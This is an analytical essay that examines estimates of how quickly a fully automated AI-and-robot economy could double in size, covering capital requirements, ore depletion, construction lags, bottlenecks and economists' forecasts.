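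All workers, physical ones included, also need computing. Binder starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 1 PFLOP/s is plausibly enough to match a human brain. People work about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so replacing one takes about 0.23 PFLOP/s running around the clock. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 PFLOP/s and can therefore replace about 130 workers. With its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking, it costs about $425,000. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks. (Binder says about a week, which seems to be a slip.)

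| Plant hours | Free labor | Central estimate | Robots and computing at 10 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency utilization | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

On the central estimate, paying for the robots and data centers that serve as workers barely slows growth. In the fastest-growing mix, robots are 1.4% of output and data centers 0.5%. Construction is 19.5%, up from 4.7% today, and machinery is 17.1%, up from 1.1%. An economy of digital minds growing at full speed would mostly make buildings, machine tools and metal.

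The tenfold test assumes ten times as much computing per worker and a $300,000 robot, which is roughly what low-volume humanoids cost now. At emergency utilization, this lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. The growth rate falls by two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so Binder's later statement that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly understates the effect, though growth would remain explosive. The test also covers only a small part of the uncertainty about computing, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

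### Worse ore

A fast-growing economy would use up the best mineral deposits and have to mine poorer ones. Getting a ton of metal from ore with half the metal content means digging up and crushing twice as much rock, so Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a ton of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's metal content.

Copper is the most important case. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Humanity has mined roughly 800 million tons of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would require roughly another 800 million. By the end of that doubling, miners would be working ore with 0.37% copper, and each ton of copper would take 1.4 times as much mining capital as it does today.

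| Capital needed per ton of metal (today = 1) | Economy 2 times larger | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (heat-resistant magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium (some hydrogen-making equipment) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

These increases hardly affect the growth rate, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, λ at emergency utilization would only fall from 0.79 to 0.77. With more realistic increases for all minerals, Binder puts the total loss at about 0.02. Oil and gas are a much larger part of the economy, and running short of them would slow growth far more.

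The estimates only cover the first few doublings, though. At λ = 0.59, the capital stock would grow tenfold in about four years. It would then contain about 8 billion tons of copper, while geologists estimate the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion. Ore grades would also be falling toward about 0.1%. Below that, copper sits inside ordinary silicate rock instead of separate ore minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down at this point.

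Aluminum could replace much of the copper. An aluminum wire conducts 61% as well as a copper wire of the same size but weighs a third as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminum. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large. Aluminum ore is practically unlimited, so a copper shortage seems unlikely to stop growth, provided there is enough electricity to smelt the aluminum. Dysprosium and iridium are harder to replace without a loss of performance. Their cost multipliers probably matter less than whether their mines could expand on time.

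### From 0.85 to 0.59

Binder then combines the corrections, doubling the capital per dollar of output in mining and fuel extraction to allow for both poorer ore and the cost of replacing fossil fuels. New equipment sits idle for an average of one month before producing anything, and new buildings for six.

| | Emergency utilization | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 1.38 |
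| After paying for robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| After costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| After delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time | 1.2 years | 9 months |

At current plant hours the same corrections give 0.45, a doubling every 18 months. All these figures assume that the economy reinvests everything.

Binder describes the estimate both as a maximum and as a conservative lower bound. It is the maximum for an economy that keeps using 2017 production methods, but a lower bound if better methods follow automation. Hanson and Binder could therefore both be right about different stages. But the calculation undercuts Hanson's claim that factories today can usually double capital in a few weeks to a few months, because the US figures give six months even with free labor, no delays and every plant running every hour of the week.

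### Other estimates of about a year

Several other people have arrived at similar numbers. How much confidence this adds depends on whether they got there separately.

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how long robots would initially take to double in number. One of their two methods compares US manufacturing's capital with its yearly output, which gives about two years. They lengthen that estimate to account for the time it takes to build factories and the cost of robots to replace human labor, which now makes up about half of production costs. They then shorten it because automated factories could run day and night, and because they guess that very capable AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They end up at roughly a year or less. The adjustment for AI management is the largest and least certain, and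 Binder's calculation has no equivalent.

Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working three times the hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But this price includes only a small charge for the robot's share of a factory, whose cost the owner may spread over ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the factory has to pay for itself in one year too, which makes that charge ten times larger.

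Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years after this correction. A quick calculation supports this range. The robot's earnings match the corrected price after about 13 months if a fifth of the $100,000 is factory cost, and after about two years if all of it is. Cheaper AI labor in robot production brings their estimate back down to about a year or less, although they trust this method less than the other. They write of about one year in some places and of "a few years, rather than months or decades" in another. They present the note as rough work, so the vaguer wording is probably closer to what they believe.

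One cited precedent is that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. This is fairly weak evidence, because all three industries drew their labor and materials from a much larger economy.

In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu's calculation starts with an Nvidia H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If the chip ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four to seven months. Besiroglu rounds this to a doubling time "on the order of a year".

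Besiroglu's calculation leaves out robots, factories and power plants. It uses the same brain estimate as Binder, but Binder assumes each chip replaces about 16 workers, partly because a chip can work around the clock. On Binder's figures, the chips pay for themselves in weeks, and doubling takes a year only because buildings and machinery are slower to reproduce. Besiroglu gets a similar answer from the chips alone, so the two results agree partly by accident. Besiroglu offered the calculation mainly as an example of a specific prediction, in contrast to economists' general objections about bottlenecks. Elsewhere in the interview, Erdil defends a growth rate of 30% a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years.

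Binder also mentions the researcher Carl Shulman (2023) as one of the people close to AI development who imagine much faster growth than most economists do. But Binder doesn't include Shulman in the list of estimates that agree on about a year, so Shulman's view shouldn't count as further support for that figure.

The list includes Hanson's 1998 growth model, but most of that model's acceleration comes from falling computer prices, which Binder doesn't assume. It also includes work by Trammell and Korinek, which supports the direction of Binder's result more than the specific number.

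*Even If Workers Could Live On Air* (2014) used 2001 input-output data to calculate the maximum growth rates of countries and regions if wages were zero. The US figure is 107% a year, a doubling in just under a year. This is also close to Binder's result, but only by coincidence, because the calculation effectively assumes that inputs take exactly one year to become outputs. If they took six months, the same table would give 107% every six months. The calculation also includes only the inputs that industries use up, and no factories or machines. Its results vary implausibly between countries, from 145% in Peru to 9% in Bulgaria.

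The people behind the estimates are also connected. Davidson and Hadshar credit their capital comparison to Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, whose earlier work Binder's series builds on, and Davidson commented on Binder's draft. Erdil and Besiroglu used to work on AI forecasts at Epoch AI, which is also on Binder's list. All the forecasts assume full automation, and most convert dollar payback times into doubling times. Together they are probably somewhat stronger evidence than Binder's calculation alone, but much weaker than five or six independent confirmations would be.

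### What the tables can hide

In Binder's calculation, a product's influence on growth depends on how much it costs, not on how hard it is to increase production. Suppose every chip factory needs a lens worth 0.1% of its total cost, and only one company can make the lens. Even if that company needed five years to double its production, the lens would have almost no effect on λ, because lens output in the model would grow along with everything else.

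The data are also less detailed than the figure of 398 industries suggests. The input tables cover that many, but the capital data cover only about 70 broader industries, and each detailed industry is assigned the average of its group. A chip fab therefore gets the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, and such an average could easily hide a specialized bottleneck. Averaging can also lower the estimate. With only 45 industries, the US growth rate comes out at 0.54 instead of 0.61, because the coarser groups hide products that need unusually little capital. Better data on most goods might therefore raise the estimate, but a few scarce components that no dollar total would reveal could still make it too high.

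The tables also describe plants built for human workers. Some of their capital, such as offices and parking lots, would be useless to robots, and the input recipes use machines to save labor because labor was expensive. Removing that capital and changing the recipes would speed up growth, and Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* recalculates the rate with reorganized production. But nobody has run an economy of unstaffed plants, so nobody has measured how often they would break down or how much equipment they would damage. The 2017 figures include the work of millions of people who notice and fix small problems. Binder assumes that robots would do this equally well.

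In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Binder more or less agrees about Part 1, which treats slow growth as a prediction that full automation will not happen and allows that this prediction may be right.

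Binder has an answer for the case where automation is nearly complete. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This argument is good if most people could learn the remaining task, but much weaker if the task is, say, repairing lithography machines, because few people can do that today and training more takes years.

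## The case that physical capital keeps doubling times at years or decades

Most economists don't expect the economy to double monthly or yearly. Many doubt that machines will take over every task, at least for several decades, and expect human work to keep limiting output. Others accept that machines could do nearly all the work but still expect land, energy, equipment or politics to keep growth far slower. Binder's calculation assumes full automation, so it can't rebut doubts about whether that will happen, but it does contradict the view that a fully automated economy would take decades to double.

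Both camps rely on the same mechanism. When inputs are complements, so that more of one does little good without more of the others, the slowest-growing input eventually limits overall growth.

### Computing and buildings

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so extra chips don't help a data center that has no room for them. At σ = 1, which Hanson's 1998 growth formula assumes, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Between 0 and 1, extra computing raises output, but only up to a ceiling.

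Suppose an economy uses only computing (C) and buildings (B), which matter equally at the start. Computing doubles every month and buildings double every five years. If all quantities start at 1,

output = (½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

| Time | Computing | Buildings | Output, fixed recipe (σ = 0) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
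| 1 year | 4,096 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 28 |
| 5 years | 10^18 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 930 |

If production needs computers and buildings in fixed proportions, output grows only as fast as the buildings, and nearly all the new computers stand idle. At σ = 0.5, the computing boom doubles output once, mostly within the first few months, and after that the economy grows only as fast as its buildings. At σ = 0.9, the boom can raise output up to 512-fold, and the economy takes years to approach that ceiling. Whenever σ is below 1, the doubling time eventually settles at five years, but the economy could be transformed before then. At σ = 1, output doubles about every two months indefinitely.

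Estimates of σ for today's economy vary. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for substitution between tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labor in the United States. Nobody knows the value for computing and buildings in an economy of digital minds.

The example also assumes that buildings cannot double faster than every five years, which is the point in dispute. Binder's input-output tables use fixed recipes, the strictest kind of complementarity, yet the economy in them doubles in about a year because it makes all its own inputs, including buildings. So complementarity produces slow growth only when the economy cannot make some essential input quickly.

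### Human work as the slow input

People who doubt full automation think the limiting input is human work, and they have a decent historical argument. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarizes Charles Jones's version. Average US income has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, and electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet didn't change the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

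Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". They ask how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy's costs,

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by only 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely is perhaps a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 19% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = 0.5, and more than threefold at σ = 0.75. The small estimates in this debate therefore depend heavily on a low σ.

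Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth as machines gradually take over production and research. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across US private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes unlimited around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

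These simulations are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. To measure which tasks industry had automated in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. They also hold investment at 20% of GDP, whereas Binder expects fast growth mainly because an automated economy would have good reason to reinvest far more. Even in the baseline version of their slow case, growth rises toward 19% a year, which would double the economy in less than four years, though it takes more than a century to get near that rate.

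Their disagreement with Binder is therefore mostly about when machines will take over the last tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists and AI developers to their views on these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation sooner than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

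*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out when human work would remain a limit on growth forever. While computing power is finite, it is enough for some essential physical tasks to need very large amounts of it to automate. If computing power grows without limit, at least one essential physical task has to be impossible to automate with any amount. That seems unlikely, since human bodies already do all these tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human oversight of the machines' work could block explosive growth even if it were only 1% of the work. Oversight is a better candidate for a lasting limit, because people might insist on doing it themselves even after machines could.

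Many of the tasks likely to stay human have little to do with industrial growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples include calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and playing professional sports. An economy could double its steel and chip production without more of any of these. But their list also includes rewiring a renovated building, and that kind of work would matter for industrial growth.

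### One task in twenty

Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where people must still do one task in twenty, and their formula gives a much smaller gain than Binder's 20-fold. The results differ mainly because their formula keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, while Binder lets everyone who loses a job to a machine move to those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula also allows workers to move, and in this case it gives a gain of 20^(1/(1−σ)).

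| σ | Gain if nobody changes jobs | Gain if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's figure is the result for a fixed recipe when everyone moves. If nobody moved, the same recipe would give no gain at all, because a twentieth of the workforce would still be doing a twentieth of the tasks at the same rate as before. Reality would presumably fall somewhere between, depending on how quickly displaced workers could learn the remaining tasks. (Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their simulations of future growth.)

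Both columns also assume unlimited output on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that this makes the result too optimistic. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce.

Binder's argument also works much better for yearly doubling than for monthly doubling. Growing 20-fold takes an economy more than four years if it doubles every year, but about four months if it doubles every month. Binder expects people to have automated the last tasks by the end of the longer period.

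### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for the next few years are low even among people who work on AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year, a doubling time of 28 years. Official and private forecasts are usually 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, which imply doubling times of 35 and 41 years.

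These respondents allowed for continued AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario in which AI could run semi-autonomous research laboratories by 2030, and a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress, which they thought could lead to major increases in growth.

Some published estimates are lower still. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that it will raise productivity by 0.53–0.66% over a decade. These are totals for the whole period, so they would barely change the doubling time. In a reply to Acemoglu cited by Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year. Binder objects that a Nobel laureate's widely cited analysis, apparently Acemoglu's,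 essentially assumes that AI will keep its 2023 abilities for ten years. That objection looks right, given how much AI systems have improved since.

Economists who assume human-level AI forecast much higher growth. A table in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists a growth effect of 0.1–0.6% from the McKinsey Global Institute and 18% from Korinek and Suh, whose scenario includes artificial general intelligence. The low forecasts are good evidence that economists doubt rapid full automation, but because most of them don't cover that case, they are poor evidence about how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

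### Caplan's bottlenecks

Bryan Caplan's criticism of *The Age of Em* is more radical, because he grants that ems exist. In his Econlib review, he wrote that he would be "amazed" if an em economy even doubled the world's growth rate to about 6% a year, at which the economy would double roughly every 12 years. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he reads "much faster" growth as a few extra percentage points a year. Part of his argument concerns incomplete automation. If ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual slow pace. But he also expects zoning, other regulation, natural resources and location to limit growth whatever ems can do.

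Hanson replied that earlier economies had overcome similar obstacles. Caplan answered at Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He said one in a million would be a generous estimate of the odds of monthly doubling if ems arrived, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

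Caplan is probably right about what economists would say, and that a very surprising claim needs good evidence. But one in a million is an extremely confident forecast about a kind of economy nobody has seen. The two past jumps in growth, which Hanson brings up again in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, make it hard to treat every large acceleration as nearly impossible, though they don't establish a doubling time of one month.

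Caplan's boldest and least defended claim, from a later summary at Econlib, is that the world economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly". In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in a year, and suggested molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, as a way around any such limit. Nobody has built such machinery, so it can't support a forecast for the first years of an em economy, but it is a fair answer to "never". Caplan lists kinds of bottleneck but doesn't estimate how fast any of them could expand, so his argument gives no basis for choosing between a doubling time of one year and one of ten.

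### Vinding's many inputs

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that human thinking is only one of many limits on growth, and that energy, manufacturing and specialized tools will continue to limit it even if AI surpasses people at every cognitive task. Energy use and world output have historically risen together, so very rapid growth in output would probably require very rapid growth in energy production, which better software doesn't obviously cause. Hardware progress is also limited, because how fast people can make better machines depends heavily on how good their current machines are.

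This is a strong objection to the view that intelligence alone will produce fast growth. It is weaker against Binder, whose economy builds power plants and machine tools along with everything else. To defend doubling times of decades, Vinding would have to show that robots with enough machines could not build more power plants much faster than people do.

Vinding also points out that world economic growth averaged more than 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s but about 3% in the 2010s, although computers did more and more of the work. Over the same period the world economy doubled about three times, and he finds no earlier stretch of three doublings in which growth slowed. He offers this as weak evidence that the era of acceleration is over. But falling birth rates explain at least part of the slowdown, and they would matter much less once factories could make workers. Vinding also notes that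 the number of industrial robots has been growing about 12% a year, or doubling every six years. Those robots still need people around them, so their growth rate is probably a poor guide to how fast robots that could build and run their own factories would multiply.

Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds that many technologies are near their physical limits. Electric motors and pumps, for example, are already about 90% efficient, so nobody can make them ten times more efficient. Other processes have much more room, and an economy can also grow by building more motors of the same quality, as Binder's does. Efficiency limits are therefore a bigger problem for monthly doubling, which needs production to become far faster.

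Vinding wrote in 2021 that the rapid growth in computing for the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped after 2018. That is now out of date, as the world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. But world output has still grown only about 3% a year, which fits his main argument that software and computing cannot by themselves speed up the rest of the economy.

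### Limits on size

Some inputs are fixed. As Conversable Economist points out, AI cannot create more land or natural resources. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion but expresses doubt about explosive economic growth. It includes the argument that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources people now use than the world has.

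Erdil and Besiroglu put rough numbers on two of these limits. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which leaves room for about 67 times as much. Sunlight reaching the earth carries about a thousand times the energy that humanity uses. If output needed land and energy in today's proportions, growth would reach these limits fairly soon:

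| Limit | Room to grow | Time at yearly doubling | Time at monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for 30 times today's GDP | 30-fold | 5 years | 5 months |
| Habitable land | 67-fold | 6 years | 6 months |
| Sunlight reaching the earth | about 1,000-fold | 10 years | 10 months |

These limits cap the size of the economy, so they would force doubling times back to decades only after it had grown enormously, and they wouldn't slow the first few doublings. They also make it unlikely that monthly doubling could last long on earth. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* calculated that if today's cement output doubled every month, industry could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years. The commenter meant this as a prediction, but many readers would take it as a reason to doubt the premise.

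Growth may also run into limits nobody has thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth rates have risen about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the farming era and that one new bottleneck, population growth, appeared along the way. From this they estimate a 40% chance that another one appears before growth speeds up tenfold. Their formula would give roughly 48% for an acceleration to yearly doubling and 62% for monthly doubling. One past bottleneck is very little data, and their own final estimate is well below 40%, but it seems right that a larger acceleration leaves more chances for something unexpected to stop it.

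### Making and buying more of whatever is scarce

Nearly every input except land and ores is manufactured. If transformers are scarce, an automated economy can build transformer factories, and if those factories lack machine tools, it can make the tools too. Prices help direct this work. Binder expects that once automated factories become possible, investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and rising prices will bring idle plants back into use.

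A bottleneck need not last indefinitely, because high prices can pay for new factories, second shifts and a hurried search for substitutes, but how long each bottleneck would take to clear remains uncertain. A new factory produces nothing until it is built, and suppliers may hesitate to build one if they expect the shortage to end before they recover their investment. Construction, chip-making equipment and connections to the power grid are likely sources of delay. A three-year bottleneck would hardly matter to an economy that doubles every 20 years, but it could easily hold up one that is projected to double every year.

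### The fastest growth on record

As an example of rapid national growth, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained around 10% a year and once reached about 15%. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% and about five years at 15%. Small oil producers have occasionally grown much faster for a year or two. Guyana's GDP rose by more than 60% in 2022 as new offshore wells came into production, but the country relied on equipment and expertise from abroad.

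Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30% a year and argue that this is only twice China's best annual rate, and that AI could also help with the building. Their argument is reasonable for 30% growth, but doubling every year would require a growth rate about seven times China's sustained rate, and doubling every month would require about 87 times that rate.

There are good reasons to think China's record understates what an automated economy could do. Its factories needed people, who had to learn new skills, find housing and sleep, and much of its output went to consumption. The relation λ = s × p − δ gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With a savings rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, and the ratio of output to capital in US manufacturing,

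λ = 0.4 × 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.09

This is close to China's actual growth, though the match is partly luck, since the ratio comes from another country and covers only manufacturing. If the same economy reinvested everything and never ran short of workers, λ would be 0.38, a doubling every 1.8 years. This suggests that China's growth rate may have depended more on how much people saved than on a physical limit on how fast anyone can build.

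The record could also overstate what is possible, because China was catching up. It could copy existing technology, buy advanced machines abroad and sell to foreign customers. A world economy that doubled every year would have to make all its own machines.

### Regulation

Governments could also slow growth on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from certain jobs or require human supervision, and use intellectual property law to limit training data. Caplan accepts that ems would presumably start out in the most welcoming country, but he points out that even the most welcoming places have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten people in power.

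The usual reply to the argument that regulation would slow growth is that competition would make restrictions hard to sustain. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and that if the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the military and economic rewards of AI to be so large that controls on it would work less like the regulation of nuclear energy than like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they don't rule it out.

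Their historical example is Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading. But Britain never tried to slow the technology's use at home, so the example doesn't show that governments can't do that. Nuclear energy is probably the closer comparison for data centers and robot factories, which need land, permits and a power connection.

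Competition also takes time to work. A government might allow the robots only after seeing a rival pull ahead, and each factory would still need approval. Hanson treats such delays as postponing the em era, but every round of construction would need new permits. If the economy doubled every month, a six-month approval process would last six doublings. Binder expects some country to allow the robots, and over several decades that seems likely. But to build its own industrial base, that country would first need chips, machine tools and minerals, many of them from countries that might have refused.

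## How construction time limits growth

A half-built factory has already used up steel, concrete and labor, but it produces nothing. The construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce. Hanson's 1998 model leaves lags out, and in Binder's calculation they lower the growth rate only from 0.70 to 0.59 a year. That may be optimistic, given how long power plants and planning permits can take.

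### Growth with a lag

Part 3 of Binder's series considers an economy with a single kind of capital that reinvests everything it makes. Suppose each unit of working capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital starts working after a lag of τ years. The capital that starts work today then came from the machines that were running τ years ago:

growth in capital today = a × (capital τ years ago)

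If the economy grows steadily at rate λ, its capital was smaller by a factor of e^(λτ) back then. Dividing both sides by today's capital gives

λ = a × e^(−λτ)

An economy adds new machines only as fast as it could make them when construction began, and it was smaller then. Without a construction lag, the growth rate λ equals *a*. A lag slows growth, and it slows a fast-growing economy more, because that economy was much smaller when it started work on the machines it is now switching on.

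The formula is easier to use in reverse. For a doubling time of T years, capital has to yield

a = (0.693 ÷ T) × 2^(τ ÷ T)

so every doubling time that fits into the lag doubles what capital has to produce. (The formula ignores wear, so the real requirements are somewhat higher.)

| Doubling time | Lag | Yield needed without a lag | Penalty for the lag | Yield needed (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.69 | × 1.4 | 0.98 |
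| 1 month | 1 month | 8.3 | × 2 | 17 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 8.3 | × 64 | 530 |

For an economy to double every year with a six-month construction lag, its capital (factories, mines and power plants) must produce about its own value each year. By Binder's figures, US plants could nearly do this at emergency utilization. Doubling every month with a one-month lag requires capital to produce 17 times its own value each year, which is twelve times Binder's theoretical maximum of 1.38 for free labor and plants that never stop. With a six-month lag, monthly doubling requires about 530 times capital's own value each year, or its own value every 16 hours.

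### Why more productive capital helps so little

Better factories would raise *a*, but they can't make up for slow construction. These are the doubling times that the formula gives:

| Yield (a) | No lag | One-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 13 days | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 6.5 days | 27 days |

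With no construction lag, making capital ten times as productive makes the economy grow ten times as fast. Once the lag exceeds the doubling time, the same tenfold increase in productivity barely halves the doubling time, because nearly all the extra output goes into projects that haven't started producing. For an economy with a yield of 10 and a six-month lag, cutting the lag to one month would speed up growth about as much as making all its capital ten times as productive.

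Suppose a factory can produce goods worth as much as itself in a month, in line with Hanson's estimate. The economy would then double in three weeks if there were no construction lag, and in about three months if the lag were six months.

Construction lags give little support to projections that doubling will take decades. Binder's growth rate of 0.79 per year, which already accounts for the cost of robots and computing, implies a doubling time of 11 months. An average lag of one year would lengthen that to 17 months, and a lag of four years to about two and a half years. Lags alone would produce a doubling time of ten years only if capital took an average of about 35 years to start producing anything.

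### From building time to lag

Builders spend money throughout a project. If they spread it evenly over a one-year build, they spend the first dollar twelve months before completion and the last just before it, so the average lag between spending and completion is about six months. Binder therefore uses half the construction time as the lag, so the six-month average Binder assumes for buildings corresponds to a one-year build.

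The halving rule applies only while money is still being spent. Testing and commissioning come after that, so they add their full length to the average lag. Nine months of even spending followed by three months of commissioning gives an average lag of seven and a half months, rather than the six months found by halving the full year.

Money spent on data centers sits idle for less time than the rule suggests, because the most expensive parts go in last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. If a two-year project pays for its hardware three months before the data center starts running, and for everything else a year before on average, the average dollar is spent about six months before.

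Using half the construction time as the effective lag also underestimates the delay when growth is very fast. In an economy that doubles every month, the resources used at the start of a six-month project come from an economy 64 times smaller than the one that will use the finished building, so diverting them reduces growth far more than diverting the same amount at the end. The effective lag is therefore almost four months instead of three.

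### How long factories take

Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, supposedly built in 168 days. That figure seems to be a mistake. Monika (2019), in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt*, reported that 168 workdays passed between Tesla's application for a power supply and the site receiving electricity. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Shanghai Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* also describes a six-month project to connect the power. The confusion may have started with the summary line of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019), which says Tesla went "from permits to a finished plant" in 168 working days.

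Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months to go from groundbreaking in January to readiness for production in October, according to Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019). Most of that time went to the building itself. Liao (2019) reported in August, in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line*, that the first phase of construction had taken seven months, with the assembly lines still to come. In October the factory was making only trial cars while Tesla waited for its manufacturing license. Tesla aimed to make 1,000 cars a week by the end of the year, about a third of the plant's capacity.

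Tesla has since built a battery factory nearby, which took nine months from acquiring the land to making the first product, compared with twelve for the car factory, according to the Shanghai government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025). Building quickly did not obviously raise costs, since Tesla put the car factory's cost per unit of capacity about 65% below that of its Model 3 production in the United States.

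Most factories take one to two years to build, according to Binder. Binder's main estimate already allows a year, so the ten-month figure doesn't undermine it. But the figure weakens the suggestion that robot crews working around the clock could build factories in three to six months, because that suggestion is based on the belief that people already build them in about six.

### How long data centers take

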